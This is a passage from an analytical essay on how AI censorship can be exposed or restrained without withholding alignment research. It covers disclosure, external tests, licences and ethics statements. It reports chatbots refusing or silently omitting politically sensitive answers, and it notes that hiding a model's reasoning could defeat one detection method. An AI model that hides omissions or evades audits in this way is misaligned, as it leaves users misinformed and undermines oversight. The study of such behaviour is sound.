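Even so, the companies kept only the methods secret, not the existence of the discoveries. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) describes earlier rumours that AI companies were withholding such findings, and the Financial Times reported the two companies' role two days before they confirmed it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Other laboratories also learned from the announcement that there were weaknesses to find. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge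 that not all laboratories are American, and since two laboratories found weaknesses separately, a third might too.

Announcing a result while withholding the details would work much less well for an alignment method, because safety researchers need the method itself, whereas a bank needs only the warning. If a company announced that it could reliably train a model's values but kept the details secret, the announcement would not make anyone else's AI safer, but it would encourage Alibaba and DeepSeek to look for the method.

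A delay also helps only if defenders can use the time. Internet users can move to new encryption, and makers of circumvention tools can prepare before a paper on the firewall is published, but people in China could do very little about a more obedient chatbot.

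## What can be done short of withholding research?

The writers who have pressed the objection hardest want AI companies to publish more about alignment. Ball and Hackemann ask for disclosure, independent tests, competing models, public education and franker ethics statements. Wang and Göksel add transparency reports, appeals, funding for research on measuring and evading censorship, and laws that don't push companies to suppress too much. Most of these measures need a government that will enforce or at least tolerate them, so they restrain companies much better than they restrain a state that does the censoring.

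### Disclosure, transparency reports and appeals

If independent auditors could see a company's alignment policies, methods and datasets, they could compare what the company says about its chatbot with what it trained the chatbot to do. Ball and Hackemann suggest extending the EU's AI Act, which already makes developers disclose training methods and data to the authorities.

The Act has a gap where one company builds a chatbot on another's model. In *Guided Intelligence*, MPF, Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, warns that Europeans could come across Chinese government narratives in such a chatbot without knowing where the model came from. MPF also found in its tests that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the slant. Requiring companies to name the underlying model would be an easy addition to the Act.

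A company could publish regular transparency reports listing the subjects it restricts and the government orders it has followed. Internet platforms already publish counts of government requests to remove content. Such reports are more necessary for chatbots because, as Liu and colleagues point out, anyone can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who receives a refusal sees it. A report could have revealed that a hidden OpenAI system prompt in 2024 included an instruction to refuse general questions about voting.

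Appeals would let users challenge a chatbot's refusal. On social media, a successful appeal restores the post. A chatbot writes each answer from scratch, so a successful appeal would help other people only if the company then changed the chatbot's filter, instructions or model.

In China, companies already disclose their keyword lists and test questions to the regulator, which checks that they censor enough. Appeals there could endanger users by drawing attention to the fact that they had asked about a forbidden subject. Reducing legal liability might stop an American company from refusing too much, but the Chinese government uses liability to make companies censor. Ball and Hackemann concede that nobody has yet worked out what to do when the state is the malicious actor.

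Disclosure is also hard to check. Wang and Göksel note that outsiders can't afford to retrain a large model to confirm what a company says about its training.

### Tests that work without the developer's help

Ball and Hackemann therefore also want standard tests that outsiders can run on any chatbot they can access. This is the remedy most likely to work on a state's own chatbot, because the testers don't need permission. The tests can expose censorship but cannot make the state stop censoring.

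One of the broadest tests so far is the Ghent University audit that found the most political censorship in two Russian models. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked language models about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. About 3.3 per cent of the 156,486 answers they analysed were refusals. To find silent omissions, they had another language model record whether each answer mentioned facts such as a person's part in war crimes or contribution to human rights. They counted an omission when a model left out a fact that most models mentioned.

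This method misses anything that most models leave out. It also covers only people with a Wikipedia article in all six languages, which probably excludes many local journalists and activists whom a single government wants forgotten.

Different chatbots may often omit the same things. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board, which found that major chatbots, including American ones, are more likely to refuse to criticise restrictive governments than other governments. Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

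Most other tests concern China. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. Because this test covers only that party's talking points, a model that repeated the Vietnamese government's propaganda could get a perfect score.

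CAISI's testing for censorship has also been irregular. CAISI (2026) gave no censorship score for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, and neither did two July reports, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for the models they covered.

Private testers have continued, but their results are hard to compare. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of questions about China to models in several languages and found that some Chinese models criticise the government. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and got balanced answers only 17 to 41 per cent of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

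Questions about other countries can still measure Beijing's influence. In CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, Kimi switched to Party messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics in another country's politics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Yadav and colleagues moved topics censored in China to other countries and found that the country made no difference to how often models refused. But a topic censored in China is not necessarily taboo in Thailand, so a test of Thai censorship needs questions from people who know the country.

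Testers can sometimes find forbidden subjects without knowing them beforehand. Rager and colleagues wrote a program that gets a model to name subjects it avoids, checks whether it really refuses them, and uses each one to look for more. It found about 30 of the 36 kinds of request that the developers of Tülu 3 had trained it to refuse. Simply asking Tülu 3 found about 28, but on a DeepSeek model, only the program uncovered the political subjects. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answer to see which facts the answer leaves out. A company could defeat this method by hiding the reasoning.

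### Paying for wider tests

Some of the newest measurements come from companies that could benefit from the results. In October 2026 Interpretic AI measured political censorship in an Alibaba model and released its own uncensored version. As of 1 November nobody seemed to have replicated the result independently, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). The result may be right, but a company that offers an uncensored model has a reason to find a lot of censorship in the original.

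Independent funding, as Wang and Göksel propose, would help, and most of the money would have to go to people. Suppose testers wrote 200 questions for each of 50 countries and put them to 20 models in two languages, five times each (these figures are invented). That makes 2 million answers, which would cost about $3,500 at 500 tokens each and DeepSeek V4 Pro's price of $3.48 per million tokens. Writing the 10,000 questions would cost $150,000 at half an hour each and $30 an hour. The testers would also have to pay people to keep the questions up to date.

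That is a small sum for a government, but funding for this kind of work has been shrinking. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026) includes an appeal for donations next to a note about its reduced coverage. Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* describes how cuts to American foreign aid have also hit programmes against digital repression and censorship.

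### More models and better-informed users

Test results are of little use to people who can't switch to another chatbot. Ball and Hackemann therefore want many competing models. They compare them to newspapers, none of which is perfectly neutral, though readers can choose among several.

A censoring state can keep people from switching to a less censored chatbot by banning foreign ones, as China does, and making every domestic one pass the same test. Competition helps people more in freer countries, though the Oversight Board's results suggest that rival models can share the same gaps. Open weights make it easier to start a competitor, but a ministry can also build its own model on them, as the Chinese projects built on Llama show.

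In support of public education, Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that even short lessons help people recognise misinformation. Those lessons were not about chatbots, and similar lessons may work less well for them, because an answer that leaves something out can look normal. A state that censors chatbots usually controls the schools as well. People who live under censorship may already know it exists, but they still need another source of information.

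### What researchers wrote when they had to

Ethics statements are aimed at researchers rather than companies or states. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to discuss its possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". Words meaning "positive" were more common than words meaning "negative", though Ashurst and colleagues admit that counting words is a crude measure. They also cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement.

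The conference had told authors they could opt out if their work was too general to have a foreseeable application. Authors opted out for a quarter of the papers on theory, compared with 1 per cent of those on the social aspects of machine learning. A new alignment method could easily qualify as too general, and that generality makes it useful to a censor.

Some authors took the task seriously. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, and discussed misuse in detail. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that official guidance was limited. A single year with so little guidance is not a fair test of the idea. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that asks whether authors have discussed negative effects. ICML still asks for a statement but offers a ready-made sentence for work whose effects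 are "well established". Ball and Hackemann, who presented their paper at ICML, think this encourages authors not to bother.

Ethics review had more effect on what NeurIPS published. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that in 2020 the conference sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statements or removed problematic datasets. Authors probably think harder about a review that can get their paper rejected than about a statement nobody grades. But rejecting alignment papers because censors might use their methods would be a form of withholding, and it would have limited effect because the authors could still post the papers online.

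A useful statement about an alignment method would cover who could misuse it, what they could use instead, and whether releasing the code or data makes a difference. The statement would not stop a ministry that reads the paper from using the method, but it might persuade the paper's authors to leave out a dataset or publish a way to detect the method's use.

### Licences that forbid repressive use

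Researchers can also release their work under licences that forbid certain uses, which could include political censorship. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) describes how the owner of a model or program can license it this way and sue anyone who breaks the terms.

Such licences are fairly common. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories that had adopted them by the end of 2023. A year and a half later, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found them on 12.1 per cent of the almost 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face. Ordinary open-source licences, which allow any use, covered 61.5 per cent.

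A company with foreign customers has reasons to obey a licence's restrictions. It may own property that a foreign court can seize, and its customers may not want a supplier that breaks contracts. A ministry has much less to fear, because the licence's owner would probably have to sue in the ministry's own country. Llama's licence restricts how people may use the model, but researchers with ties to the Chinese military built on the model anyway.

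The owner also has to discover the breach. McDuff and colleagues say that tools for tracking whether users obey these licences are "severely lacking", especially for small research groups. A censor who wants to stay within the rules can choose a model without such conditions, such as Alibaba's Qwen or France's Mistral.

Licences are also a weak control on alignment methods because copyright can cover a training library, and perhaps a dataset, but not the idea in a paper. Anyone who reads how DPO works can write their own code for it.

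A badly worded licence could favour the censor. Bans on using a model to break the law are among the most common conditions in McDuff and colleagues' sample. If "the law" means local law, such a ban would allow a ministry to censor a chatbot but prohibit a dissident from removing the censorship.

### Publishing alignment data to expose censorship

The call for disclosure conflicts with the objection to publishing. If companies published their alignment policies, methods and datasets, as Wang and Göksel would like, censors could read them too. Rager and colleagues could check their program against Tülu 3 only because that model's developers had published its safety data, which a censor can also download.

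The conflict is less serious for some materials than for others. The public can learn a lot about censorship from a list of the subjects a company restricts and the approved answers, but the list is of little use to a foreign ministry with different taboos. A detailed training recipe would be more useful to the ministry and less informative to the public. A company could therefore publish the list and show the recipe only to auditors, as Ball and Hackemann's proposal would allow.

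Auditors would then have to be independent of the government as well as the company, which is difficult in the countries where censorship is worst. Researchers who develop new tests would still need a few fully open models like Tülu 3.

Tests have a milder version of the same problem. A ministry's engineers could train a chatbot to pass if every question were public, but testers could prevent this by keeping some questions private.

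Anyone who thinks published alignment methods help censors substantially should therefore hesitate to demand full public disclosure from companies. Ball and Hackemann can demand it with less tension because they never claim that censors get their tools from published research.
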